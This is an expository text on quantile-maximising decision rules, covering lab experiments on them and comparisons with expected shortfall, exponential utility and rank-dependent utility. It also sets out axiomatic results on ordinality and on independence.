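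For their 2020 paper, de Castro and colleagues ran an experiment with 61 undergraduates at the University of Arizona. In the first part, each student made 242 choices between two lotteries. The safer lottery paid $6 or $10. The riskier one paid $2 or $16 in half of the choices and $2 or $24 in the rest. They varied the probabilities in steps of 0.1 and covered every combination. At the end, each student received a $5 fee plus the result of one decision drawn at random.

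The confidence rule predicts that the student will choose the riskier lottery if it pays its top prize with probability α or more, because it then secures $16 or $24, which is more than the safer lottery can pay. Otherwise the riskier lottery secures only $2, and the student will choose the safer one. The odds in the safer lottery and the size of the riskier lottery's top prize should not affect the choice.

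For each student, the researchers estimated a quantile and, for comparison, an expected-utility model in which utility is the payoff raised to some power. They counted how many of the student's choices each model predicted correctly. A model predicts the riskier lottery when it assigns that choice a probability above a threshold, and they tried three thresholds.

In the second part, the students chose rules directly. In each of eight rounds, they picked one of six, and a computer used it to make 121 choices for them. Three rules maximised the average of earnings, of their square root or of their square. The other three maximised the amount that the student had at least a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of earning, so these were confidence rules described in plain words. A quiz beforehand checked that the students understood the rules.

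| Way of classifying the 61 students | Confidence rule | Expected utility | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better predictions, threshold 0.4 | 21 | 38 | 2 |
| Better predictions, threshold 0.5 | 19 | 40 | 2 |
| Better predictions, threshold 0.6 | 25 | 35 | 1 |
| Picked one type of rule in at least 5 of 8 rounds | 19 | 29 | 13 |
| Picked one type of rule in at least 6 of 8 rounds | 13 | 17 | 31 |
| Picked one type of rule in at least 7 of 8 rounds | 10 | 12 | 39 |

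In the working paper, the confidence rule describes 30% to 50% of people better than expected utility does, depending on the measure. The published version, *Do people maximize quantiles?* (2022), gives 32% to 55%. Expected utility did better for most students in the first part, but on average the two models' rates of correct prediction differed by less than one percentage point.

The average estimated τ was 0.42, which is a confidence level α of 0.58. About 80% of the students had a τ between 0.3 and 0.6, or an α between 0.4 and 0.7. Treating the whole group as one person gave an estimate of α = 0.65. Women had a higher average α than men, at 0.62 compared with 0.55. These levels are far below the 0.95 or 0.99 that banks use, but the students were playing for a few dollars and could not lose money.

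Raising the top prize from $16 to $24 gives a sharper test, because it should not affect anyone who follows the confidence rule. The average estimated α hardly changed, but the students as a group chose the riskier lottery more often when the prize was larger, so at least some of them took its size into account. They responded less than the expected-utility model predicts for a person with a fixed utility curve. That model fits both sets of choices only if the students are more risk-averse at the higher prize.

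It is unclear how much this supports the confidence rule. Three of the six rules on offer were confidence rules, so a student who picked at random would choose one in half of the rounds on average. If all 61 students had picked at random, about 22 would have chosen confidence rules in at least five of the eight rounds, but only 19 did. The strictest count, of students who chose them in at least seven rounds, is better evidence, because random picking would produce only about two such students and there were ten. However, 39 students did not choose either type of rule in at least seven rounds.

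The first part has a similar limit. Each lottery had only two payoffs, so a student who thinks "take the big prize if the odds look good enough" would make the same choices as someone who maximises a secured payout. Lotteries with many payoffs would distinguish the two. The probabilities also varied in steps of 0.1, so the choices cannot distinguish an α of 0.62 from one of 0.68. The researchers compared the rule only with a single-parameter utility function. They acknowledge that a more flexible function might do better, and suggest testing the rule against prospect theory, a model in which people weigh probabilities unevenly. They do not expect the same τ to hold at all stakes, and give a million-dollar prize as an example.

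The mathematics index MaRDI lists six later works that cite *Do people maximize quantiles?*, and none of their titles suggests a direct replication of the experiment. The index may well miss other citing works.

In a different test, *Experiments on portfolio selection* (2022), an overlapping team of de Castro, Galvao and colleagues asked 71 students to divide money between two assets in 90 online tasks. Each risky asset's payoff was equally likely to fall anywhere in a stated range. The researchers compared the confidence rule with a rule that maximises the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The mean-variance rule did better when they grouped the results by person, but the confidence rule generally did better when they grouped them by task. They consider the results by task more informative.

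Each rule fails on some of the tasks. When one asset paid a sure 2 and the other anything from 0 to 20, most students kept less than a quarter of their money in the safe asset, which is close to the all-or-nothing choice that the confidence rule predicts. As the sure payoff rose, the students moved money to the safe asset gradually, whereas the rule predicts that they would move it all at once. They also split their money between an asset paying 0 to 16 and one paying 0 to 20, even though the second is at least as likely to reach any given payout. When the ranges were 0 to 2 and 0 to 20, they came closer to putting everything in the better asset. The researchers conclude that people follow the confidence rule more closely when the difference between two assets is easy to see, and spread their money when it is not.

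*Spectral Aggregation of Quantile Preferences* (2026) cites work by de Castro and colleagues and by Almeida and colleagues as showing that quantile levels are "crucial drivers of behavior" in laboratories, portfolio selection and firms' investment. The two experiments support a weaker conclusion for the laboratory, that the confidence rule predicts the choices of a sizeable minority of students at least as well as a simple rival does.

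Economists have also estimated α for an institution. In *Implicit quantile preferences of the Fed and the Taylor rule*, Montes-Rojas, Toledo and colleagues (2025) model the US Federal Reserve as a quantile maximiser that wants inflation and output close to target and dislikes abrupt changes in interest rates. Using quarterly data from 1954 to 2025, they calculate the best interest rate for each quantile and find the quantile whose rate is closest to the actual one. They find that the Fed was mostly "dovish", with some "hawkish" periods, and take its dovishness as a sign that it may worry less about bad outcomes than simple interest-rate rules suggest.

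A pair of numbers such as inflation and output has no natural order from worst to best, so Montes-Rojas and colleagues must first combine the two into a single score, using a utility function they assume is quadratic. A different utility function could produce a different estimate of the bank's caution from the same interest rates.

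## Does the rule run from expected value to maximin?

Some researchers present the confidence rule as adjustable between average-case and worst-case choice. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) apply this idea to image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Standard training minimises a classifier's average loss. Adversarial training minimises its loss under the worst small change to each picture. Robey and colleagues instead set aside the worst share ρ of the changes to each picture and minimise the highest loss among the rest. This is the confidence rule applied to losses, with α = 1 − ρ, and they write that it "bridges the gap" between the other two methods.

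The claim holds at the worst-case end but not, in general, at the average-case end, as Robey and colleagues acknowledge.

### The cautious end

At α = 1, an option secures only what it is certain to reach, its worst payoff, so the rule is maximin.

If the list of payoffs is finite, the rule agrees with maximin before α reaches 1. In the running example, every option secures only its worst payoff once α is above 0.95.

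At α = 1, the rule matches maximin only if maximin is restricted to outcomes with positive probability. Suppose a gamble pays 1 once a repeatedly flipped coin lands heads, and 0 if it never does. An endless run of tails is conceivable but has probability 0, so the secured payout at α = 1 is 1. Maximin applied to every conceivable outcome would value the gamble at 0. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) contains a similar game and leaves out the endless play for the same reason.

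Probabilities otherwise play no part at α = 1. Rostek shows that if α is strictly between 0 and 1, an observer who sees enough of an agent's choices can infer a unique probability for every event. If the agent follows maximin or maximax, the observer can infer only which events the agent considers possible.

### The other end

As α falls towards 0, an ever smaller chance is enough to secure a payout, so the rule ends in maximax, not expected value. (At exactly 0 every payout passes the test, however large, so S₀ needs a separate definition as the best payoff.)

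Adding expected values to the earlier list of choices shows what happens on the way down.

| Confidence level | Choice | Expected value of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.6 | A | 40 |
| Above 0.1, up to 0.6 | B | 68 |
| Above 0.001, up to 0.1 | C | 125.5 |
| Up to 0.001 | D | 5 |

An agent who keeps lowering α ends up choosing D, which has the lowest expected value of the four options. The expected value of the choice does rise at first, which may be why the claim sounds plausible.

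C has the highest expected value, but that is not why the agent chooses it when α is between 0.001 and 0.1. If C's top prize were 101 instead of 1,000, its expected value would drop to 35.6, below those of A and B. The agent would still choose C at α = 0.1, because C would secure 101 and B secures 100.

No other α reproduces expected value either. With α = 0.1, the agent prefers a 10% chance of 100 to a sure 99, and prefers a sure 1 to a 9% chance of 100. Changing the probabilities gives a similar pair of choices for any other α between 0 and 1.

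### The middle

The claim is more plausible at α = 0.5, where the secured payout is the median. If an option's payout distribution is symmetric and has a single median, its median equals its mean. An agent with α = 0.5 who chooses among such options therefore maximises expected value.

Normal distributions meet this condition. As α rises from 0.5, the rule gives more weight to the standard deviation, until it chooses the option with the smaller standard deviation whatever the means. So for normal payoffs the rule does move from expected value towards the worst case, but it does so as α rises from 0.5 to 1.

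Symmetry is not quite enough without the single median. The earlier coin flip for 100 or nothing is symmetric around 50 but secures 100.

Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, state the claim more carefully. They train programs on data from several settings, such as wildlife photographs from different cameras, for use in new settings. The uncertain result is the program's loss in a randomly drawn setting, and they minimise the level that this loss stays within with probability α. They show that this is the worst-case problem at α = 1, and the average-case problem at α = 0.5 if the mean and median loss coincide for every program under consideration. They call α = 0.5 the "typical" case, and in one set of tests they draw α from between 0.5 and 0.99, which keeps it on the cautious side of the median. *Algorithms for Adversarially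 Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the proposition with the same condition.

In the earlier paper, Robey and colleagues require the distribution of changes to the picture to be symmetric, but the condition should apply to the distribution of the losses that those changes cause. For example, if a change δ is equally likely to fall anywhere from −1 to 1 and the loss is δ², the changes are symmetric, but the losses have a mean of 1/3 and a median of 1/4, so their distribution is not symmetric.

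For a continuous payoff with no gaps, some α makes the secured payout equal to the mean, but which α depends on the shape of the distribution. It is 0.5 for a normal distribution. It is about 0.37 for an exponential distribution, which has a long tail of high payoffs, and about 0.63 for the mirror image, which has a long tail of low payoffs.

Robey and colleagues consider the gap inconsequential in practice because they want robust classifiers and so use values of α close to 1. That is a fair answer for their purpose, but it doesn't help an agent who wants to start from risk neutrality and add a little caution. With α = 0.5, an agent would accept a gamble with a 51% chance of winning 1 and a 49% chance of losing 1,000, because the chance of winning 1 is above 50%, even though the gamble's expected value is about −489.

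### Expected shortfall

An agent who wants a scale from expected value to maximin can use expected shortfall, the average payoff over the worst share β of cases. The agent sorts the payoffs from worst to best and takes them in order until their probabilities add up to β, counting only part of the last payoff's probability if necessary. The agent then averages these payoffs, weighting each by the probability counted.

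For B with β = 0.5, the worst half of cases includes all those with a payoff of 20, which have probability 0.4, and enough of those with a payoff of 100 to make up the remaining 0.1. The expected shortfall is (0.4 × 20 + 0.1 × 100) / 0.5 = 36.

This is also the average of the secured payouts at all confidence levels from 1 − β to 1:

ES_β(X) = (1/β) ∫ S_a(X) da, with a running from 1 − β to 1

At β = 1 the average covers every case, so it is the expected value. As β approaches 0, only the worst payoff remains.

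| β | A | B | C | D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 0 | A |
| 0.1 | 40 | 20 | 15 | 0 | A |
| 0.5 | 40 | 36 | 27 | 0 | A |
| 0.75 | 40 | 57.3 | 28 | 0 | B |
| 0.9 | 40 | 64.4 | 28.3 | 0 | B |
| 0.95 | 40 | 66.3 | 79.5 | 0 | C |
| 1 | 40 | 68 | 125.5 | 5 | C |

The agent switches from A to B where 100 − 32/β = 40, which gives β ≈ 0.533. It switches from B to C at β ≈ 0.936, once enough of C's 1,000 counts towards the average. It never chooses D.

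Unlike the secured payout, expected shortfall also depends on the size of rare losses. If the agent lost 10,000 in C's bad 5% of cases, C's expected shortfall over the worst 10% would fall from 15 to −4,985. Diversifying never makes expected shortfall worse than the average for the separate holdings, but it can lower the secured payout.

Another way to compute expected shortfall shows why it ranges from expected value to maximin. *Risk-sensitive safety specifications for stochastic systems using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2019), which applies the measure to the costs of control systems, describes it as the expected value under the worst allowed change to the assumed probabilities. Any outcome's probability may be multiplied by up to 1/β, as long as the total stays at 1. With β = 0.5, the chance that B pays 20 can double from 0.4 to 0.8, which gives an expected value of 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 100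 = 36, as before. With β = 1, no probability can change, so the result is the original expected value. With β close to 0, the worst payoff can become certain, so the result is that payoff, as in maximin.

For normal payoffs, expected shortfall, like the payout used by the confidence rule, is the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. An agent who uses expected shortfall therefore makes the same choices as one who uses the confidence rule with some α above 0.5. The multiple is 0 at β = 1, about 0.80 at β = 0.5 and about 1.75 at β = 0.1, which matches a confidence level of about 0.96. The two rules can rank options differently only when the payoff distributions differ in shape.

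*Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) lists conditional value-at-risk, average value-at-risk and expected tail loss as alternative names for this measure. Some authors give the level as 1 − β, so that 0 stands for the mean.

### Exponential utility

Expected utility can also span the two rules if the utility function has the right form. Let u(x) = −exp(−θx), where a positive θ measures how sharply the curve bends. The sure sum that the agent considers as good as option X is

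V_θ(X) = −(1/θ) ln E[exp(−θX)]

*Eliciting reference measures of law-invariant functionals* (2025) lists the corresponding measure, the entropic risk measure, as one of the three most popular one-parameter families, along with expected shortfall and value-at-risk.

When θ is small, expanding the exponential and the logarithm gives

V_θ(X) ≈ E(X) − (θ/2) × variance of X

so V_θ approaches the expected value as θ approaches 0. For the other end, let m be the worst payoff and p its probability. The average of exp(−θX) is at least p exp(−θm), from the worst payoff alone, and at most exp(−θm), since no payoff is lower than m. Taking logarithms gives

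m ≤ V_θ(X) ≤ m + (1/θ) ln(1/p)

The last term shrinks to 0 as θ grows, so V_θ approaches the worst payoff. *Additive consistency of risk measures and its application to risk-averse routing* (2013) gives the limits in both directions. If θ is negative, the agent seeks risk, and as θ goes to minus infinity, V_θ approaches the best payoff. So the family runs from maximax, through expected value at θ = 0, to maximin.

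| θ | A | B | C | D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 40 | 68 | 125.5 | 5 | C |
| 0.001 | 40 | 67.2 | 92.5 | 1.0 | C |
| 0.01 | 40 | 60.1 | 38.6 | 0.1 | B |
| 0.1 | 40 | 29.2 | 23.8 | 0.0 | A |
| 1 | 40 | 20.9 | 3.0 | 0.0 | A |

The choice moves from C to B at θ ≈ 0.0025 and from B to A at θ ≈ 0.044, in the same order as with expected shortfall.

In *Finding equilibria*, Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini (2025) compare a sure $1 with a lottery that has the same expected value, paying $40 with probability 1/40. An agent with exponential utility takes the sure dollar for any positive θ and the lottery for any negative θ, so the choice changes at risk neutrality. Under the confidence rule, the agent takes the lottery only if α is at most 0.025. Expected value is the natural standard for a choice repeated many times, but a person who plays once and urgently needs a dollar has good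 reason to take the sure one.

As with the confidence rule, prior wealth does not affect choices under exponential utility, because adding 100 to every payoff adds 100 to V_θ. But θ depends on the units. An agent who switches from dollars to cents multiplies every payoff by 100 and must divide θ by 100 to keep the same preferences, whereas a confidence level stays the same.

Robey and colleagues use this kind of difference to defend the confidence rule. They consider two existing training methods that do run from the average case to the worst case over changes with positive probability. One is the exponential formula applied to losses. They object that its parameter, θ, has no clear relation to how robust the resulting classifier is, so a user cannot easily choose a value, and that training becomes unstable at high values. With the confidence rule, a user who wants a classifier to withstand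 99% of changes can set α to 0.99. In that respect α is easier to interpret than θ, even though θ covers the range that people often attribute to α.

### Mixing the mean with the extremes

The most direct way to connect expected value and maximin is to take a weighted sum of the two:

(1 − λ) E(X) + λ min(X)

Setting λ to 0 gives expected value, and setting it to 1 gives maximin. In the example, C wins up to λ ≈ 0.68 and A wins above that. B never wins, because A overtakes it at λ ≈ 0.58, when C is still ahead of both. Two rules can therefore agree at both ends and still lead to different choices in between.

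The mixture has some of maximin's wastefulness at every λ above 0. If an option whose worst payoff was 0 gains a one-in-a-billion chance of losing 10,000, its score falls by about 10,000λ. Its expected shortfall over the worst 10% of cases would fall by only 0.0001, plus a hundred-millionth of whatever payoff the loss displaces.

Hurwicz's rule mixes the two extremes and leaves out the mean:

h max(X) + (1 − h) min(X)

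Here h, between 0 and 1, measures optimism. Leonid Hurwicz proposed the rule in 1951 for agents who have no probabilities. As Brice and colleagues point out, Wald's maximin is the case h = 0. At h = 1 the rule is maximax, so it matches the confidence rule at both extremes, but it behaves very differently in between. In the example, the agent chooses A up to h = 0.008 and D above that, never B or C. The agent switches to D at such a low h because the rule does not discount D's prize of 5,000 for having only one chance in a thousand.

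Rostek calls Hurwicz's rule perhaps the closest existing relative of the quantile rule, but notes that it needs cardinal utility, because the agent has to add payoffs, and that it ignores everything about the probabilities except which outcomes are possible.

### Weights on ranked outcomes

Most of these rules are weighted averages that differ only in how they weight the results. C is equivalent to 100 equally likely results, ranked from best to worst: ten of 1,000, 85 of 30 and five of 0. Expected value gives each result a weight of 1/100. The confidence rule with α = 0.9 gives all the weight to the 90th result, so under that rule C is worth 30. Expected shortfall with β = 0.1 gives each of the last ten results a weight of 1/10. Five of them are 30 and five are 0, so C is worth 15.

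The confidence rule cannot reach expected value because it always puts all the weight on one result. Changing α only changes which result that is. To get from expected value to maximin, an agent has to start with equal weights and gradually shift them towards the worst results.

Bassett, Koenker and Kordas (2004), in *Pessimistic Portfolio Allocation and Choquet Expected Utility*, call a rule pessimistic if it is a mixture of expected shortfalls at different levels. The weights never fall as the results get worse. The mixture can put extra weight on the worst result, and maximin is the extreme case that puts all the weight there.

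In one family they give, the agent imagines drawing from the option m times independently and receiving the worst result. The option's value is the expected value of that worst draw. When m = 1, this is ordinary expected value, and as m grows, it approaches the worst payoff.

For B, the worst of m draws is 100 only if all m draws are 100, which has probability 0.6ᵐ. The value is therefore 20 + 80 × 0.6ᵐ.

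| Draws (m) | A | B | C | D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 68 | 125.5 | 5 | C |
| 2 | 40 | 48.8 | 36.8 | 0.0 | B |
| 3 | 40 | 37.3 | 26.7 | 0.0 | A |

The parameter does not have to be a whole number, so the agent can adjust it as finely as needed.

Economists call this general approach rank-dependent utility. John Quiggin introduced a version in 1982 under the name anticipated utility, and David Schmeidler and Menahem Yaari developed related theories later in the decade. The philosopher Lara Buchak has since argued that it describes how people choose and is also a rational way to choose.

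*Risk and Tradeoffs*, by Buchak, begins with two people who both prefer a sure $50 to a coin flip for $100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob values the second $50 as much as the first, but would rather be sure of getting something. An expected-utility theorist has to explain both choices with a concave utility function. Buchak thinks this misdescribes Bob, whose reason has to do with the gamble as a whole rather than how much he values any amount of money.

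Buchak therefore adds a risk function, r, to the utility function. Sort the payoffs from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, and let qᵢ be the probability of receiving xᵢ or more. The risk-weighted expected utility is

REU(X) = u(x₁) + r(q₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(qₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

The agent starts with the worst payoff, which is certain, and adds each possible improvement weighted by r(p), where p is the probability of getting that improvement. The function r has r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1, and never falls as p rises. If r(p) = p, the formula gives expected utility. If r(p) = p², the coin flip is worth 0 + 0.25 × 100 = 25 to someone who values money linearly. This is the expected value of the worse of two independent draws, because the chance that both reach a given payoff is the square of the chance that one does.

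With u(x) = x, the rules discussed so far correspond to these weights and risk functions:

| Rule | Weight on the ranked results | Risk function r(p), for p between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Equal on all | p |
| Confidence rule | All on one result, a share α of the way from the top | 0 below α, 1 from α upwards |
| Expected shortfall | Equal on the worst share β, none on the rest | 0 up to 1 − β, then a straight line up to 1 |
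| Worst of m draws | Increasing towards the worst | pᵐ |
| Mean and minimum | Equal on all, with an extra λ on the worst | (1 − λ)p, with a jump to 1 at p = 1 |
| Hurwicz's rule | h on the best, 1 − h on the worst | h, with jumps at p = 0 and p = 1 |
| Maximin | All on the worst | 0, with a jump to 1 at p = 1 |

Exponential utility with θ above 0 is missing from the table because no weights on ranks can reproduce it. If an agent weights results only by rank, doubling every payoff doubles the value of the option. At θ = 0.01, B is worth 60.1, but B with its payoffs doubled is worth 105.2, which is less than twice as much. Exponential utility still fits Buchak's framework, with r(p) = p and a curved utility function.

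Because r can be chosen freely, Buchak can account for preferences that expected utility cannot. In Maurice Allais's 1953 problem, most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. No utility function yields both preferences under expected utility, but r(p) = p² with square-root utility yields both.

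The confidence rule does not produce both preferences either. The first requires an α of at most 0.1, so that the 10% chance is enough to secure $5 million. The second requires an α above 0.99, so that the 1% chance of nothing counts. An agent with an α between these values is indifferent in the second choice, since both options secure $1 million.

### Infinite weight on one rank

Buchak's stricter version of the theory requires r to rise without jumps or flat stretches. Improving any possible outcome then makes a gamble better, which Buchak regards as part of choosing suitable means to one's ends. The confidence rule and maximin both fail this requirement because they give most outcomes no weight.

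Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, shows how to give one rank absolute priority while still giving the others positive weight. The usual risk function runs from 0 to 1, so the weights add up to 1. Easwaran lets it run to infinity. For example, if r(p) = −ln(1 − p), then r grows without limit as p approaches 1, so the worst outcome gets infinite weight and every other outcome gets a finite, positive weight.

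An agent with this risk function prefers the option with the better worst outcome. If the worst outcomes are the same, the agent compares the weighted sums of the remaining outcomes. C and D both have a worst payoff of 0, so an agent who follows ordinary maximin is indifferent between them. Under Easwaran's rule, the weighted sum of the remaining payoffs is about 192 for C and about 5 for D, so the agent prefers C.

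Agents who all put the minimum first can still differ in how cautious they are about everything else. Easwaran compares an even chance of 2 or 0 with a gamble that pays 2, x or 0 with probability 1/3 each. The minimum is 0 in both. An agent maximising expected value is indifferent when x is 1. An agent with r(p) = −ln(1 − p) is indifferent at x ≈ 0.83, and one with r(p) = tan(πp/2), which also goes to infinity at p = 1, is indifferent at x ≈ 0.73. The agent with the tangent function is more cautious in this comparison, since a smaller middle prize makes up for the lower chance of 2.

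Easwaran distinguishes this from leximin, where the agent compares two gambles at the lowest level where they differ. A leximin agent also breaks ties in the minimum, but always to avoid the next-worst results, however large the gains elsewhere. No risk function with ordinary numbers as values can represent leximin, because each level would need infinitely more weight than the one above it.

Infinite weight can also go at the median, which produces what Easwaran calls a "maximedian" rule. The agent compares medians first, as under the confidence rule with α = 0.5, and uses the other outcomes to break ties. Suppose the agent must choose between B and a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise. Both secure 100 at α = 0.5, so an agent following the confidence rule is indifferent. Under the maximedian rule, the agent takes B because it pays 20 more in the bad cases.

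## What the rule keeps and breaks of rational choice

The confidence rule puts all the weight on one result, so an agent who follows it never has to add payoffs together and needs to know only their order. Most of the rule's advantages and most of its faults come from this.

### Outcomes that can only be ranked

Suppose a patient has to choose between two treatments. Treatment P always leads to a partial recovery. Treatment Q leads to a full recovery with probability 0.6 and to no recovery with probability 0.4.

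To compare expected utilities, the patient has to assign numbers to the three results. If no recovery is 0, a partial recovery is 1 and a full recovery is 2, then P has an expected utility of 1 and Q has 1.2. If the numbers are 0, 3 and 4, P has 3 and Q has 2.4. Both sets of numbers are in the right order, but the patient would choose Q with the first set and P with the second.

Under the confidence rule, the patient can choose without assigning numerical values to the outcomes. At α = 0.5, Q secures a full recovery, so the patient takes Q. At α = 0.9, P secures a partial recovery and Q secures none, so the patient takes P.

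Manski gives a short proof that this holds in general. Let m be a continuous, strictly increasing function, which changes the numbers but not their order. X is at least u exactly when m(X) is at least m(u), so

P(m(X) ≥ m(u)) = P(X ≥ u)

The payout m(u) therefore passes the test at α whenever u does, and the largest payout that passes is

S_α(m(X)) = m(S_α(X))

Since m keeps the order of any two numbers, it also keeps the order of any two secured payouts, a property called ordinality. Rostek gives careers, exam grades and online ratings as examples of outcomes that have an order but no natural distances. Ordinality can also help an adviser who must make one recommendation to many people and is willing to assume only that they all prefer more to less.

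Manski and Mullahy use ordinality to propose a new way of evaluating medical treatments. Health economists usually measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years, on a scale from 0 (dead) to 1 (perfect health). For averages on this scale to make sense, a gain from 0.2 to 0.4 must be worth as much as a gain from 0.6 to 0.8. A planner who judges a treatment by how the person at a chosen rank from the bottom fares doesn't have to compare gains, but still has to judge who is worse off than whom.

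Social choice theorists have known this rule since 1980 as positional dictatorship, because one position in the ranking determines the choice, but Manski and Mullahy know of no earlier applied work on it. They propose a way to estimate upper and lower limits for quantile welfare from surveys in which people trade length of life against health, and they try it on recent UK data. Other health economists have suggested using the median to reduce the influence of extreme answers, but Manski and Mullahy use quantiles to avoid relying on cardinal utility.

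### Outliers and missing averages

Other supporters of the rule care more about its resistance to extreme payoffs. Suppose an insurer's loss on a contract exceeds x with probability 1/x, for every x from 1 upwards. The average loss is infinite, because the probability of large losses falls too slowly as they grow. A second contract with every loss doubled is clearly worse, but its average loss is also infinite, so expected value cannot rank it lower. Expected shortfall cannot either, because the average over the worst 5% of cases is infinite for both. At α = 0.99, the rule ranks the first contract higher, because it secures −100 and the second secures −200.

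*Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* notes that a quantile is well defined for every distribution, including those with tails too fat for an expected utility to exist. Rostek mentions non-life insurance, finance and studies of income as fields where averages that don't exist are a practical problem.

Resistance to outliers can also discourage people from exaggerating. In a model by Rostek, a planner asks citizens how dense a road network they want, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each citizen's true preference is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale. If there are ten citizens and the planner builds the average of their answers, a citizen who wants 0.52 should answer 0.7. The other nine answers are expected to average 0.5, so answering 0.7 brings the expected result to 0.52. Anyone who wants 0.55 or more should answer 1.

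If the planner builds the median answer instead, exaggeration never helps. A citizen above the median cannot raise it by giving a higher answer. In Rostek's simulations, the median gave higher expected welfare than the average for every number of citizens, even though the planner aimed to maximise total welfare. But preferences in the model are symmetric, which favours the median. If they were lopsided, the median of honest answers could be far from the density that maximises total welfare.

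### Why an ordinal rule has to be a quantile

The confidence rule respects weak stochastic dominance. If option X is at least as likely as option Y to reach any given payout, X reaches Y's secured payout with probability at least α, so X secures at least as much as Y. Manski considers this property perhaps the most basic test of whether a rule is reasonable.

*An axiomatization of quantiles on the domain of distribution functions* (Chambers, 2009) proved that quantiles are essentially the only rules that are ordinal and pass this test. A rule here assigns a single value to each payoff distribution, and it is ordinal if changing the scale of the payoffs changes the value in the same way. The theorem also needs a continuity condition, which determines whether the lower or the upper quantile applies in a tie.

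An ordinal rule cannot use averages. Suppose a rule values a coin flip for 100 or nothing at 50, and the scale is then changed so that 50 becomes 70 while 0 and 100 stay where they are. The coin flip's payoffs are unchanged, so its value should still be 50, but ordinality requires the value to move with the scale, to 70. Only 0 and 100, the two amounts the coin can pay, avoid this contradiction. By the same reasoning, an ordinal rule must value any option at one of its own possible payoffs.

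This still leaves open which payoff the rule picks, and whether it picks the same rank for every option. A uniform distribution can be stretched and squeezed into any other distribution with a bounded range and no gaps. So if the rule picks the 10th percentile of the uniform distribution, it must also pick the 10th percentile of all these others.

*One axiom to rule them all* (Fadina, Liu and Wang, 2022) extends Chambers's theorem by letting the changes of scale have flat stretches, so that different payoffs can become equal. With this slightly stronger form of ordinality, the theorem no longer needs to assume dominance or continuity. The paper also considers rules that must still work when the scale is reversed, so that gains become losses. For distributions without gaps, only the median meets this requirement. An agent who wants to treat gains and losses alike therefore has a reason to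 use α = 0.5.

Similar results hold when the agent has no probabilities. *Quantiles and Medians* (Chambers) and *Quantiles under ambiguity and risk sharing* (2024) show that ordinal rules are then quantiles based on a capacity. A capacity gives each event a weight, but the weights need not add up as probabilities do.

The target-probability rule is not an exception, because it violates Chambers's ordinality when the target is fixed. If the target stays at 50 while all payoffs double, A's certain payoff rises from 40 to 80, and an agent who preferred B to A now prefers A. Manski shows that the rule is ordinal and respects weak dominance, but he rescales the target along with the payoffs.

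### The pivotal event

Rostek starts from an agent's choices instead of probabilities. The agent chooses among acts, each of which specifies an outcome for every state of the world. Rostek proves that the agent's choices satisfy five axioms if and only if the agent maximises some quantile.

Three of the axioms are the same as, or close to, axioms of expected utility theory. The agent must rank all acts consistently (ordering) and must not be indifferent between all of them (non-degeneracy). It must also be possible to divide the world into events so small that adding one of them to a bet does not overturn a strict preference (event continuity).

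Suppose two events cannot both happen, and an agent would rather receive the better of two prizes if the first happens and the worse one if the second happens than the other way round. Under the comparative probability axiom, changing what the agent receives if neither event happens may make the agent indifferent but must not reverse the preference.

The central axiom is pivotal monotonicity. Every act has a pivotal event, in which it yields a single outcome, and the agent judges the act by that outcome alone. The other outcomes can change without affecting this judgment, as long as none goes from better than the pivotal outcome to worse, or from worse to better.

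For C at α = 0.9, the pivotal event is the one in which C pays 30. The agent would be indifferent if the top prize fell from 1,000 to 31, or if the worst payoff fell from 0 to −10,000. If the 30 rose to 35, the agent would prefer the new version of C. Rostek sums this up as "pick a typical outcome and discard the tails". The agent's attitude to risk determines which outcome counts as typical. At α = 0.05, the typical outcome would be 1,000.

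The axioms also explain why an observer can infer a unique set of probabilities only if α is strictly between 0 and 1. To find out which of two events an agent considers more likely, an observer usually offers a choice between two bets, one on each event, with the same prize. Suppose the agent has α = 0.5 and assigns probability 0.3 to event E and 0.2 to event F. Neither bet yields the prize with the required confidence, so the agent is indifferent between them, and the observer can't tell which event the agent considers more likely.

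Rostek solves this by adding a third event, G, to both bets. If G has probability 0.25 and cannot happen together with E or F, the agent wins the first bet with probability 0.55 and the second with probability 0.45. Only the first secures the prize, so the agent prefers it, which shows that the agent considers E more likely than F.

At α = 1, a bet secures the prize only if the agent is certain to win, and as α approaches 0, any chance of winning is enough. In both cases, no third event can separate two possible events that cannot both happen. At every α between 0 and 1, the agent's attitude to risk and beliefs can be inferred separately. *A Smoothed GMM for Dynamic Quantile Preferences Estimation* (2026) lists this separation of tastes from beliefs among the advantages of the quantile rule.

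An agent who satisfies every axiom except comparative probability still maximises a quantile, but may do so using a capacity, which need not be additive, instead of a probability. The axiom can therefore be used to test whether a person's beliefs behave like probabilities.

### Independence

None of Rostek's axioms amounts to independence, the central condition of expected utility theory. Independence requires an agent who prefers X to Y to also prefer a gamble between X and some third option Z to a gamble between Y and Z at the same odds.

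The confidence rule violates the independence condition. Suppose α is 0.6 and the agent can have either a 70% chance of 100 or a sure 40. The rule selects the gamble, because its chance of paying 100 is above 60%. If each option is then given a 20% chance of paying nothing, the agent faces a 56% chance of 100 or an 80% chance of 40. The rule now selects the 40, because the chance of 100 has fallen below 60%.

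| Option | Secured payout at α = 0.6 |
|---|---|
| 100 with probability 0.7, otherwise 0 | 100 |
| 40 for certain | 40 |
| 100 with probability 0.56, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| 40 with probability 0.8, otherwise 0 | 40 |

The agent prefers the chance of 100 in the first pair and the chance of 40 in the second. This looks irrational because the second pair adds the same risk of getting nothing to both options, so it seems that the agent should ignore that risk. An agent who learned that the added risk had not come about would also want to switch back to the chance of 100.

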